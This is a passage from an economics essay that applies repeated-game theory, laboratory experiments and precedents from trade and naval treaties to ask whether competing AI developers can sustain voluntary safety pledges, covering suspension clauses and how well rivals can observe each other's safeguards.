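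Retaliation also has to hurt, so p must be lower than c. In models of AI races, this condition does not always hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the risk of disaster is low and a further condition on discounting is met, two firms that start level at the safety threshold race forever in every equilibrium, even if they can threaten each other. One reason is that advancing together raises both firms' profits, so at low risk a threat to race deters little. In a more general version of the model, however, the prospect that both will race later can get firms to hold back now.

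Retaliation need not be permanent. Suppose the rival relaxes for T periods and both developers then return to the pledge. Deviating does not pay if the gain is no larger than the discounted losses:

d − c ≤ (c − p)(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

The gain in the example is 2. For each length of retaliation, the table shows the loss and how likely the competition must be to continue if the pledge is to hold.

| Length of retaliation | Loss to the deviator, valued today | Lowest discount factor that sustains the pledge | Lowest chance of continuing |
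|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.33 | 1.00 | Out of reach |
| 2 periods | 2.21 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 3 periods | 2.80 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Permanent | 3.97 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Two periods of retaliation are barely enough to keep the pledge in force when the discount factor is 0.665. Longer retaliation leaves more room for error about the discount factor, but it also harms both developers more if a false alarm triggers it.

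### What the folk theorem establishes

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that the same reasoning applies to many other games. In an equilibrium of a one-shot game, each player's choice is the best reply to the others'. Friedman showed that an outcome that gives every player more than this equilibrium can last when the game is repeated indefinitely, if the players care enough about the future. His players respond to any deviation by returning to the one-shot equilibrium for good, as the two developers do when they relax permanently.

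*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the result to every outcome that gives each player more than the worst payoff the others can force on that player. This always holds with two players, but with more it requires some way of rewarding those who carry out a punishment, since punishing may lower their own payoffs.

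The theorem also supports undesirable outcomes, since a very unequal pledge can be as self-enforcing as a fair one. In the example, the developers could alternate between periods in which both keep the pledge and periods in which only A relaxes. A would average 4 and B only 1.5, but a sufficiently patient B would still accept this, because it would get only 1 if both relaxed.

It is also an equilibrium for both developers to always relax, at any discount factor, because relaxing is the best reply to a rival that always relaxes. The folk theorem shows that two developers could sustain a pledge without an enforcer, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

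The prospect of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if players are patient enough, and a small drop in patience can be enough to end it. Patience is measured by the discount factor, the weight a player gives the next period's payoffs relative to the current period's. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium at any discount factor below 0.5 is for both players to defect (relax, in the developers' case) in every period. At exactly 0.5, there are many other equilibria, including permanent cooperation. A modest change in how long developers expect the competition to last could therefore remove the basis for their pledges.

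### Which outcome people reach

If a developer keeps its pledge and its rival relaxes from the start, the developer gets 0 instead of 1 in the first period, before it can respond. If the rival is also following a trigger strategy, keeping the pledge is worth about 1.97 more than relaxing. Keeping the pledge is therefore better if the developer thinks the chance that its rival is following a trigger strategy is at least 1/(1 + 1.97), or about 34%.

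The confidence a developer needs that its rival will keep the pledge rises quickly as the discount factor falls. At 0.6, it must think the rival at least as likely to keep the pledge as to break it, and at 0.5 it must be certain. So when the discount factor is only slightly above 0.5, the pledge can hold in theory, but any serious doubt about the rival would undo it.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University undergraduates play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, in 18 sessions. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue, with a fixed probability of 1/2 or 3/4. When a game ended, the students got new partners and started another, so each played between 23 and 77 games. A student who defected alone got 50 points and the partner got 12. If both defected, each got 25, and if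 both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session.

| Chance of another round | Reward for mutual cooperation | Lowest chance at which cooperation is an equilibrium | Belief in partner needed to cooperate | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | No belief is enough | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
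| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation was an equilibrium in five of the six versions of the game, but most students cooperated in only two of them. The differences between versions grew as students gained experience. In the one version where cooperation was not an equilibrium, the cooperation rate fell from 29% in the earliest games to under 6% in later ones. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but students had to be more than 50% confident that their partner would cooperate for it to be worthwhile, the rate fell from 31% to 22%. In the remaining versions it rose from 47% to 71%.

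Each developer needs to think the other is at least 34% likely to keep the pledge. Students cooperated 39% of the time when this threshold was 38%, and 61% of the time when it was 27%. This suggests that people with the developers' payoffs would start by keeping the pledge about half the time, and that two of them choosing independently would both do so in about a quarter of cases. The estimate is rough because the students played anonymously and risked only a few dollars. Developers can publish what they intend to do, and a believable pledge might raise a rival's confidence above 34%.

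The pattern also appears in data from multiple laboratories. For their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, journal version 2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies, including some of their own. By the seventh game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it was not. The gap was much smaller in the first game, at 51% compared with 34%.

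That difference matters for AI developers, who are playing their first game with one another and will not have dozens more to learn from. Inexperienced players responded only weakly to the incentives, so the developers' early choices may depend more on habit and expectation than on the discount factor. The effects of early choices can also persist. In the survey, people were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they usually faced someone new.

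People seldom use the fixed retaliation that works in the example. In the 2011 experiment, the most common cooperative strategy was tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. The researchers estimated that nobody punished a defection for two rounds and then forgave it in five of the six versions of the experiment, and that about 24% used this strategy in the most favorable one. A developer that wants its rivals to expect two periods of retaliation would probably have to announce it.

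The danger of the race may also affect which strategies survive. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of their AI-race experiment, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Under their reference settings, players who always chose Unsafe came to dominate when the private risk of Unsafe development could reach at most 10%. When the maximum was 60%, the winners started with Unsafe and then responded to the opponent's last move. Players who started with Safe and responded in the same way prevailed only when the maximum was 90%. The settings that best fitted the participants' choices involved much more noise, so these results are better evidence about the incentives than about how people behave.

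### A known last period

A known last period undoes the pledge in theory, because the developers reason backward from it and relax from the start.

People only partly follow this logic. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of the same expected length that had a fixed number of rounds. Players cooperated significantly more when the end was random, but they also cooperated in the fixed games. The survey describes a collapse of cooperation near the end as characteristic of fixed-length games. It also mentions a public-goods experiment in which a random end did not raise average contributions, though contributions dropped more steeply when the end was fixed.

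Doubt about the other player can be a reason to cooperate even when both know when the game will end. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss earlier work in which each player thinks there is a small chance that its opponent will act against its own immediate interest. Suppose developer A thinks that B might follow a permanent trigger strategy out of conviction, and expects B to relax at once otherwise. The competition will last exactly ten periods, so later payoffs are discounted only for patience, at 0.95 per period. If A relaxes immediately, it gets 5 at most once. If it keeps its pledge until the last period and B has the conviction, A gets 3 nine times and then 5. A does better to keep its pledge than to relax at once if the chance that B has the conviction is above about 7%. With only two periods left, the chance has to be above about 36%.

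A developer's values can help sustain a pledge even when its rivals mostly doubt them, because a self-interested developer would also have a reason to keep its pledge for a while, so that rivals stay unsure of its motives. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that different kinds of small doubt can support almost any outcome possible in an endlessly repeated game. Doubt about a rival therefore makes restraint possible again, but doesn't make it likely.

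*Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) describes another possibility, in which cooperating makes defection less attractive over time. A developer that has kept its pledge for years might have customers who chose it for its safeguards and staff who would leave if it dropped those safeguards. If that reduced the payoff for relaxing alone from 5 to 2 by the last period, each developer would prefer to keep the pledge as long as the other did. Both could then keep it in the last period, and the risk of losing that cooperation would discourage either from relaxing earlier.

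AI developers probably do not know exactly which period will be the last. But they may come to believe that the next one or two generations of models will decide the competition, especially if AI systems start doing most of the research. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, which gives its rivals a reason to ask how many periods are left.

### A deviation that wins the race

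A single deviation might also decide the competition, and that prospect weakens the threat of retaliation just when the temptation is greatest.

Suppose that relaxing alone gives a developer a chance w of winning outright by the next period, and that winning is worth 20 at that point. If the deviation does not win, the rival retaliates permanently, and the deviator's remaining payoffs are worth 1/(1 − 0.665), or about 3, from the next period on. The deviation is then worth

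5 + 0.665 × [20w + 3(1 − w)],

or about 7.0 + 11.3w. Keeping the pledge is worth about 9.0. The two are equal when w is about 17%, and any higher chance of winning breaks the pledge. If winning is worth 50, a chance of about 6% is enough.

These figures depend heavily on the value of winning, which nobody knows. A developer that thinks the winner will control a technology more valuable than all others would value a win at far more than 20. One that expects its advantage to last only a few months would value a win less and be less confident of winning. If, as Rodriguez argues, automated research would make a lead keep growing, a small head start would be more likely to be decisive, and a decisive lead would be more valuable.

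Greater patience normally helps a pledge, but it can hurt one when firms can eliminate one another. Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, studies firms that may go bankrupt and leave the market permanently, with stronger firms more likely to survive a price war. He finds that under some conditions, including that no new firms can enter, patient firms start a price war immediately and continue it until at most one remains. This happens in every equilibrium, so no trigger strategy can prevent it.

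The payoffs in the example suggest why. A win worth 20 corresponds to about 6.7 per period. If two developers fight until one is eliminated, and each is equally likely to survive, each can expect an average of about 3.35 per period after the fight, which is more than the 3 per period from sharing the market. A very patient developer cares little about losses during the fight, but an impatient one may prefer to avoid them. Wiseman likewise finds that impatience can make collusion easier.

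In a related model by Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015), the threat itself can break down. The model has two firms, and a firm disappears if it cannot meet its financial obligations. In some cases one firm would rather ruin the other than compete normally, so ordinary competition is no longer an equilibrium and the firms cannot use the usual threat of returning to it forever. The paper's modified folk theorem concerns output levels at which neither firm can bankrupt the other without going bankrupt too. For AI developers, the analogous requirement would be that neither can gain a decisive lead by relaxing safeguards for one period.

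A company that weakens a filter on dangerous requests may win some customers, but it is unlikely to get permanently ahead. It might get permanently ahead by skipping a long delay in training a model that could automate research. Retaliation is therefore better at sustaining pledges about how developers release and protect their models than pledges to hold back the most capable ones.

### More developers, unequal positions and outsiders

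Adding developers tends to make the pledge harder to sustain. Suppose that three developers divide the market that A and B shared, so that each gets 2 when all keep the pledge and about 0.67 when all relax. If a developer that relaxes alone can still get 5 by taking business from the other two, the discount factor must be at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 0.67), or 0.69. With four developers it must be at least 0.78. The developers' discount factor of 0.665 is therefore high enough for two developers but not for three. The threshold would not change if the payoff from relaxing alone shrank in proportion to the other payoffs, so the result depends on how easily customers move to a less careful company.

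Retaliation also becomes less precise, because a developer that relaxes its safeguards in response to one deviator harms every other developer, including those that kept their pledges, and they may retaliate in turn. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) emphasizes that cooperation in large groups depends on what people know about one another and which rewards and punishments are feasible. A group of AI developers is small by those standards, but relaxing safeguards across the board is an imprecise punishment even among four or five companies.

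When developers are in unequal positions, each has its own threshold, and the pledge fails if either developer's discount factor is below its threshold. Suppose the leader gets 4 and the laggard 2 when both keep the pledge, with the other payoffs unchanged. The leader needs a discount factor of only (5 − 4)/(5 − 1), or 0.25, but the laggard needs 0.75 and will break the pledge at 0.665. The leader could prevent this by giving up some of its advantage to raise the laggard's payoff to at least 2.34, for example by sharing safety tools that the laggard would otherwise have to build.

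In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed until it catches up, and only the leader holds back. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. This arrangement requires no restraint from the firm that is behind, which may make it easier to sustain than identical pledges for everyone.

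The people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment behaved somewhat similarly, choosing Unsafe more often when they were behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step ahead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This estimate was statistically significant only when the researchers also controlled for each player's first choice, so it is weaker evidence than the finding that players responded to their opponent's previous choice.

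An outsider that never made a pledge gets nothing in return for restraint, so A and B have no such benefit to withdraw in retaliation. Its effect on the pledge between A and B depends on which developers lose business to it. If it takes the same amount from each of them whatever they do, every payoff falls equally and the threshold remains 0.5. If it takes more from a developer that keeps its safeguards, the threshold rises. An extra loss of 1 per period for keeping the pledge raises the threshold to 0.75, which is too high for the pledge to hold. The pledge can survive an extra loss of at most about 0.66.

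An outsider that is far behind may therefore be tolerable. The Chinese developers that Amodei places six to twelve months behind the American ones would take less business from a careful American company than a rival at the same level would. Outsiders can even add stability. Wiseman finds that the possibility of new firms entering the market can make collusion easier, presumably because eliminating current rivals is worth less to a firm that would then face new ones.

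The wording of a pledge can make an outsider more damaging than it has to be. OpenAI's clause applies even if the careless developer never made a pledge. If such an outsider met the clause's condition and OpenAI suspended its pledge in response, a rival that had kept its own pledge would suffer the same loss as if OpenAI had broken its pledge, even though OpenAI would have followed its published rule.

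## When suspension is part of the rule and not a breach

The temptation to relax varies from one period to the next, and when it is strongest, the threat of retaliation may be too weak to outweigh it. If developers will relax in those periods regardless of what they have promised, a rule that permits them to do so can preserve the pledge the rest of the time, even though a suspension can harm a developer's rivals as much as a deviation does. Such a rule is state-contingent, meaning that it prescribes different conduct in different circumstances, all named in advance.

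### Periods of high pressure

Suppose that in some periods a developer in the two-developer example gets 9 instead of 5 by relaxing alone, perhaps because many large customers are choosing a supplier at once. These high-pressure periods arrive at random, both developers can see when one has begun, and the other payoffs stay the same. A developer that relaxes alone then gains 6 instead of 2 and loses only 3.97 from permanent retaliation, so each developer relaxes in a high-pressure period even if it expects its rival to keep the pledge.

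If the pledge allows no exceptions, it ends in the first high-pressure period, because both developers deviate and then retaliate permanently. That prospect also weakens the pledge beforehand, since cooperation continues only if the competition continues and no high-pressure period arrives. When one period in five is high-pressure, the effective discount factor is 0.665 × 0.8, or 0.532, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the pledge survives until the first such period. When one period in four is high-pressure, the factor is 0.499 and the pledge fails from the start.

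Suppose the pledge lets both developers suspend it in high-pressure periods and requires them to resume it afterwards. Neither treats the other's suspension as a deviation. Both get a payoff of 1 in those periods with or without retaliation, so retaliation lowers payoffs only in ordinary periods, and the future loss from deviating shrinks in proportion.

| Share of high-pressure periods | Pledge without exceptions | Future loss from deviating, if the pledge allows suspensions | Pledge with suspensions |
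|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | Holds until the first high-pressure period | 3.18 | Holds |
| One in four | Fails at once | 2.98 | Holds |
| One in two | Fails at once | 1.99 | Fails |

A developer gains 2 by breaking the pledge in an ordinary period, which is just enough to make the pledge with suspensions fail when half of all periods are exceptions. When one period in five is an exception, the pledge with suspensions is worth about 7.8 to each developer at the outset, compared with 6.4 for the pledge without exceptions and 3.0 for no pledge.

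In Rotemberg and Saloner's (1984) *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, firms that collude on prices without a contract can suspend collusion without breaking the rule. Demand varies, and firms observe it before they choose their prices. If costs per unit are constant, a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, which is worth more in a boom. The punishment that follows depends on average future demand, so it is no larger in a boom than at other times. If the firms can only collude fully or compete fully, they expect each other to compete in booms, and so they do. They don't punish each other for this, and they collude again when demand falls.

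The firms can do better than this by lowering their price in a boom just enough that undercutting is no longer profitable. The equivalent for developers is to suspend some safeguards in high-pressure periods but keep the most important ones. Suppose this gives each developer 2, and a developer that drops the remaining safeguards as well gets 5, a gain of 3. If one period in five is a high-pressure period, its future loss is about 3.57, so neither developer benefits from dropping them. Both also have more to lose by breaking the pledge in ordinary periods than they would if they suspended everything in high-pressure ones.

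The evidence for the model is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner cite earlier research on the American car industry, which found collusive pricing in 1954 and 1956 but competitive pricing in 1955, a boom year in which production rose by 45%. They also cite a railroad cartel that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. Its discipline was worst in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years in which the railroads carried the most wheat, although a price war would itself have drawn wheat from ships to trains. A later test on manufacturing industries, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little support for price wars in either booms or recessions. It did find that prices moved against the business cycle more strongly in industries with high margins, as the model predicts.

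The model also assumes that a boom this year does not make one more likely next year. Pressure on AI developers may be more persistent. If automated research kept pressure high in every later period, a developer that suspended its pledge would never reach the ordinary period in which it was due to resume it.

When AI developers relax their safeguards, the public bears much of the risk, unlike when a cartel breaks down in a boom, which benefits customers. Developers may gain most from relaxing safeguards just when a new capability makes those safeguards most valuable. A suspension clause can therefore make a pledge last longer and still permit harm at the worst time, especially if the minimum safeguards it keeps in place are weak.

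### Excuses that lenders accept

Lenders to foreign governments have long dealt with promises of this kind. No court can force a sovereign state to repay, yet states borrow, sometimes fail to repay in full, and later borrow again. In 1988 the economists Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck explained this by distinguishing excusable default from repudiation. In their account, both sides understand from the start that the state will pay less in sufficiently bad circumstances, and lenders charge a higher interest rate to cover that risk. A state that defaults in those circumstances keeps its reputation and can borrow again, while one that refuses to pay in good times has repudiated its debt and loses access to credit.

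Suspending a pledge under its own terms is like an excusable default on a loan, while violating those terms is like repudiating the debt. The comparison suggests that rivals could tolerate a suspension without retaliating, provided they knew the terms beforehand and could recognize the circumstances that allow it. They would also rely less on the pledge from the start, much as lenders charge more for a loan that may not be fully repaid.

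Reputation may be a weaker sanction than this account assumes. Other economists have objected that a state able to build up savings abroad could protect itself against bad years without its old lenders, and would then lose little by refusing to repay them. Similarly, a developer loses little by breaking its pledge if it can easily replace the customers and recruits who leave as a result.

An exception can also stay rare if using it harms the party that invokes it. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann analyzed a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps inflation low on average, but the banker responds too little when output falls sharply. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, although using it would harm the government itself. It would accept that harm only in an extreme crisis. The banker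 knows this and gives way in such a crisis, so the government does not need to act.

Lohmann's scheme works without anyone defining a crisis in advance, and a pledge could too. In the example, a developer gains 6 by relaxing alone in a high-pressure period and 2 in an ordinary one. If using the suspension clause reduced its payoff by 4, it would use the clause only under high pressure, even if outsiders could not tell when pressure was high.

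### When only the developer can see the pressure

So far we have assumed that both developers can see when a high-pressure period begins. In practice, a developer knows its own finances, customers and internal deadlines much better than its rivals do, so it can claim to be under pressure when it is not.

Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study this problem between two governments that each agree to a maximum tariff on imports. Domestic producers sometimes press their government for more protection, and only that government knows how strong the pressure is. An escape clause allows a higher maximum in exceptional times. If governments can use the clause without giving anything up, it doesn't benefit them. Each can always claim to be under enough pressure to use the higher maximum, so the lower one has no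 effect.

The same thing happens to a pledge. Suppose high pressure now affects one developer at a time, and only that developer can see it. If it may suspend freely, it gets 9 by doing so under high pressure and 5 in an ordinary period, and its rival gets 0 either way. Each developer would then claim to be under high pressure all the time, so both would relax in every period and get 1 each, as if they had made no pledge.

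Bagwell and Staiger show that a payment to the other side can solve the problem. Suppose a developer must pay its rival 3 when it suspends its pledge. Under high pressure, the developer is left with 6, more than the 3 it would get by keeping the pledge. In an ordinary period it would be left with only 2, so it would lose by falsely claiming high pressure. The rival receives 3, the same as if both had kept the pledge, so it has no reason to object. Refusing to pay would save the developer 3 once, but it would then lose at least 3.97 from permanent retaliation.

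Competing AI companies are unlikely to pay each other for permission to relax, and such a payment would not help the public exposed to the added risk. Other burdens on the developer could still discourage false claims. It could promise to fund outside safety research during a suspension, or to get approval from people who are reluctant to give it. Anthropic requires its board and Trust to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' risks, which is a burden of this kind, though perhaps a small one. Because these burdens do not compensate the rival, it still loses 3 whenever the developer suspends, and it may prefer to abandon the arrangement.

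Another remedy is to limit how often a party can use the clause. In Bagwell and Staiger's version, a government that uses it must wait one period before using it again. A government that falsely claims to be under pressure then risks having no escape when real pressure arrives. They prove that if governments are patient enough, allowing a small extra tariff on these terms can leave both better off, at least when all levels of pressure are about equally likely.

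A limit on reusing the clause is a weak safeguard when AI developers expect the race to end soon, because they then put less value on being able to use it later. Suppose each developer comes under high pressure in one period in five. At a discount factor of 0.665, the right to use the clause in later periods is worth at most about 1.7 to a developer that would lose it for good after one use. A false claim gains the developer 2, so even a lifetime ban would not prevent one. If the competition were certain to continue, a three-period ban would be enough.

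Governments can avoid these remedies if an outside body can establish the facts. Bagwell and Staiger suggest that the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has a stronger system for settling disputes than its predecessor, may have been intended to rely more on investigation and less on incentives. They leave open whether this works.

### Safeguards in trade agreements

Governments have used a suspension clause in trade rules for decades. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947, lets a government suspend a tariff concession if rising imports cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers. If it cannot agree on compensation with the exporting countries, they may withdraw concessions of equivalent value. Retaliation is therefore limited, and the rest of the agreement remains in force.

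The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, which took effect in 1995, changed these terms. A national authority must investigate before the government imposes a lasting measure. The measure can stay in place for up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the government must loosen it in stages if it runs longer than a year. For the first three years, exporting countries may not retaliate if the measure follows the rules and responds to an absolute rise in imports. In exchange, the government must generally wait as long as the measure was in force before protecting the same industry again.

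The 1995 agreement therefore relies less on compensation and more on a limit on repeated use. Bagwell and Staiger give a rationale for that limit, but they advise caution about giving up compensation and retaliation in the early years. If a government can restrict imports for three years without owing compensation or facing retaliation, only the injury test and the limit on repeated use discourage it from doing so without good reason.

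Buzard (2016), in *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, identifies a further advantage of the injury test. In her model, political pressure comes partly from events and partly from lobbying by the industry that wants protection. If the escape clause depends on total pressure, and the industry wants a higher tariff than even the clause allows, the industry lobbies until the clause applies, so the lower tariff limit is never in force. The government can report this pressure truthfully, even though the clause helped create it. Buzard argues that this could explain why the WTO's safeguards depend on measurable economic conditions and not on politics.

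A clause that let AI developers suspend a safety pledge whenever competitive pressure became severe would have the same weakness. Investors and product teams who wanted fewer safeguards could create that pressure themselves by threatening to leave or promising customers an early release. OpenAI's clause avoids this because it depends on a rival's safeguards, which the rival can weaken but OpenAI's own staff cannot.

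### The escalator clauses of the naval treaties

Between the world wars, the largest naval powers limited their fleets by treaty, with "escalator clauses" that let them exceed the limits in response to what other countries built. The first was in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which five powers signed in London in 1930. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not join that part of the treaty. Each of the three could therefore exceed its limits if it believed that shipbuilding by a country outside the arrangement materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much tonnage it would add and why, and they could then add proportionately.

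The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, signed in London in March 1936, went further by including several exceptions, each with its own condition and limit.

| Condition | What a signatory could do | Upper limit | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party to the 1922 Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit on battleship guns by April 1937 | Use larger guns | 16 inches | Automatic |
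| Any country's cruiser building materially affected the signatory's security, in its own opinion | Build cruisers of more than 8,000 tons | 10,000 tons | Notice with reasons; the others gained the same right |
| A country outside the treaty built or authorized ships beyond its limits | Exceed the limits as far as its security required | None fixed | Notice and consultation |
| The signatory was at war | Suspend any or all of its obligations | None | Prompt notice; consultation afterwards on when to restore them |

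The exception for guns was the most precise. Everyone could see whether a government had accepted the limit, the deadline was fixed, and the new maximum was known in advance, so nobody had to judge anyone's motives. The exceptions for cruisers and for ships built outside the treaty depended on how a government judged its own security. This made them easy to use, but the government had to give notice and reasons, so the other signatories could at least see that judgment.

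The treaty also gave rivals time to respond. No signatory could start building a major warship until four months after its plans had reached the others. Advance notice reduces the gain from moving first. If developer A had to announce a suspension early enough for B to suspend at the same time, A would get 1 from the start instead of 5.

According to the Navy General Board, a naval history website, the democracies included the escalator clause as a hedge because accusing another government of violating a naval treaty required solid evidence, which was not available. That is a reason to let parties respond without proving a breach, but others then have reason to distrust the response, because a government that needs only an opinion to act can form one when convenient.

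The 1936 clause had little success as a deterrent. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation, told the US Senate in May 1936 that Japan and Italy had not yet signed (Davis, 1936, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit on guns by the deadline, so the maximum rose to 16 inches. In 1938 Japan refused to disclose what it was building, and the United States, Britain and France raised the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The prospect of larger American and British guns had not persuaded Japan to join, although Japan had other reasons for staying out.

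The clause was more useful as insurance, because it let the three countries respond to Japan without abandoning the treaty. But this protection was incomplete, because Britain had started building its first new battleships with 14-inch guns in January 1937, before it knew whether the limit would rise, and those ships kept the smaller guns. A developer that designs a product around strict safeguards may similarly find it hard to change course when its clause allows it to.

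### Conditions that the clause can influence

Import surges mostly have causes outside a trade agreement, and for most signatories, so do wars. The parties can estimate how often such events will occur and decide whether the agreement can survive that many exceptions. But a rival chooses whether to relax its safeguards, and it may have read the clause that lets others suspend their pledges if it does. The clause can therefore affect how often rivals relax.

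A clause that lets a developer suspend its safety pledge when rivals relax theirs may deter rivals from doing so. If the threat works perfectly, the developer never has to suspend its pledge. By contrast, the parties benefit from a clause about outside events, such as wars or import surges, only when they use it. Frequent suspensions would be consistent with a well-designed clause of that kind, but they would mean that a clause intended to deter rivals was failing.

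The clause may also make suspensions more common, because one developer's suspension allows the others to suspend too. Suppose each developer comes under high pressure in one period in five, independently of the rest, and whenever one suspends, the others may follow. With the payoffs of the two-developer example, the developers would suspend their pledges in 36% of periods if there were two of them, 49% if there were three and 59% if there were four. The future loss from deviating would be 2.54 with two developers, 2.03 with three and 1.63 with four. The gain from deviating is still 2, so the pledge fails with four developers, although none of them is under pressure more often.

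Expectations add to this problem, because if each developer thinks the other is looking for grounds to suspend, both may relax without any outside pressure on either. Import surges are different, since governments do not cause them by expecting them. A developer might even trigger its rivals' suspension clauses deliberately if it would do better with everyone's safeguards relaxed, perhaps because customers prefer those rivals mainly for their safeguards.

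How a suspension clause should work depends on whether it changes the rival's behavior. A distant developer with its own customers and government may ignore what OpenAI or Anthropic has promised. Its carelessness is a choice, but for them it is much like a surge of imports, an outside event that their pledges don't influence. A limited suspension with a firm minimum of safeguards may then be a reasonable response. A close competitor with its own pledge is more likely to be watching. Suspending in response to that competitor affects what it does next, so the clause has to give it a reason not to relax its safeguards and, if it already has, a reason to restore them.

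The 1936 treaty had a separate exception for ships built by countries outside it. A safety pledge could likewise have different terms for developers that have made a pledge and those that haven't.

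## What rivals can observe, and the cost of false alarms

The threat of retaliation deters a developer from relaxing its safeguards only if its rivals would notice. Rivals also need to recognize when the developer has kept its safeguards, because retaliating by mistake destroys the cooperation the threat is meant to protect. How well they can do either depends on the safeguard.

### What outsiders can see

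The safeguards that rivals can observe best are those on released models. A competitor can buy access to a model, send it dangerous requests and repeat the test every week. Customers already detect changes in quality in a similar way. According to Tech Trenches, the default reasoning effort in Anthropic's coding tool dropped from high to medium for about five weeks in March 2026, with only a notice inside the product. An AI director at the chipmaker AMD reviewed 6,852 sessions and found that the median length of the model's visible reasoning had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 600. Testers would probably detect a weaker filter on dangerous requests too, if they tried the right requests.

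Most other public evidence comes from the developer. A company usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, describing the model's capabilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it applied. Outside testers can sometimes see more. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to assess how much the company's research had accelerated, and reported on November 5. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so rivals had to rely on METR's account for much of it.

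Incidents and leaks can reveal what a developer would rather not publish, but they are hard to interpret. An unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. That suggests a failure of access controls, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had relaxed them. Voluntary disclosures can also be ambiguous. Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which a rival could read as a sign of poor security or of a thorough search. According to Mathur, Amodei thought the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If rivals retaliated whenever a company disclosed a flaw, companies would disclose less.

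Rivals cannot see much of what a safety pledge covers, such as how a developer trains its models, how it uses them before release, or when it plans to start training the next one. In 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its generation, later that year, and then removed the date from its website. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported instead that Anthropic had finished the model and was using it internally to improve a smaller one. A company holding back a model for safety would have looked the same to outsiders.

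An article in Lawfare points out that companies have no clear business interest in disclosing some information about their training practices, even though governing AI well probably requires it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, so rivals may be able to observe the least about each other when the temptation to relax is greatest.

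Retaliation cannot protect a safeguard that outsiders can't observe. A developer under pressure could keep the filters that its rivals can test while cutting back on internal controls. This is a serious weakness in a pledge to hold back the most capable models, because the conduct that matters most happens before there is anything to release.

### Restraint that outsiders cannot confirm

Restraint is especially hard to observe because it often means not doing something. For example, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model. In November 2026 Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Outsiders cannot see the planned date or the new one, or tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

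A prospectus filed on October 26 gives some independent reason to believe the claim. In it, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, which scorns the delay, accepts that Anthropic probably rescheduled something. But outsiders still cannot check the dates, and a late delivery of chips could produce a similar gap between models.

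Rivals that cannot confirm a delay have little reason to delay in turn. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic similarly said that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

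A developer could make its restraint easier to check by publishing its training schedule in advance. But competitors would then know how far along it was, and it may have good reasons to hide that.

### The cost of noticing late

In the two-developer example, a developer that relaxed alone got 5 for one period before its rival responded. Suppose that the rival now notices only after L periods. The deviator gets d in each of those periods and p afterwards, if the rival then retaliates permanently. It does at least as well by keeping the pledge if

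c/(1 − δ) ≥ d(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) + δᴸp/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δᴸ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

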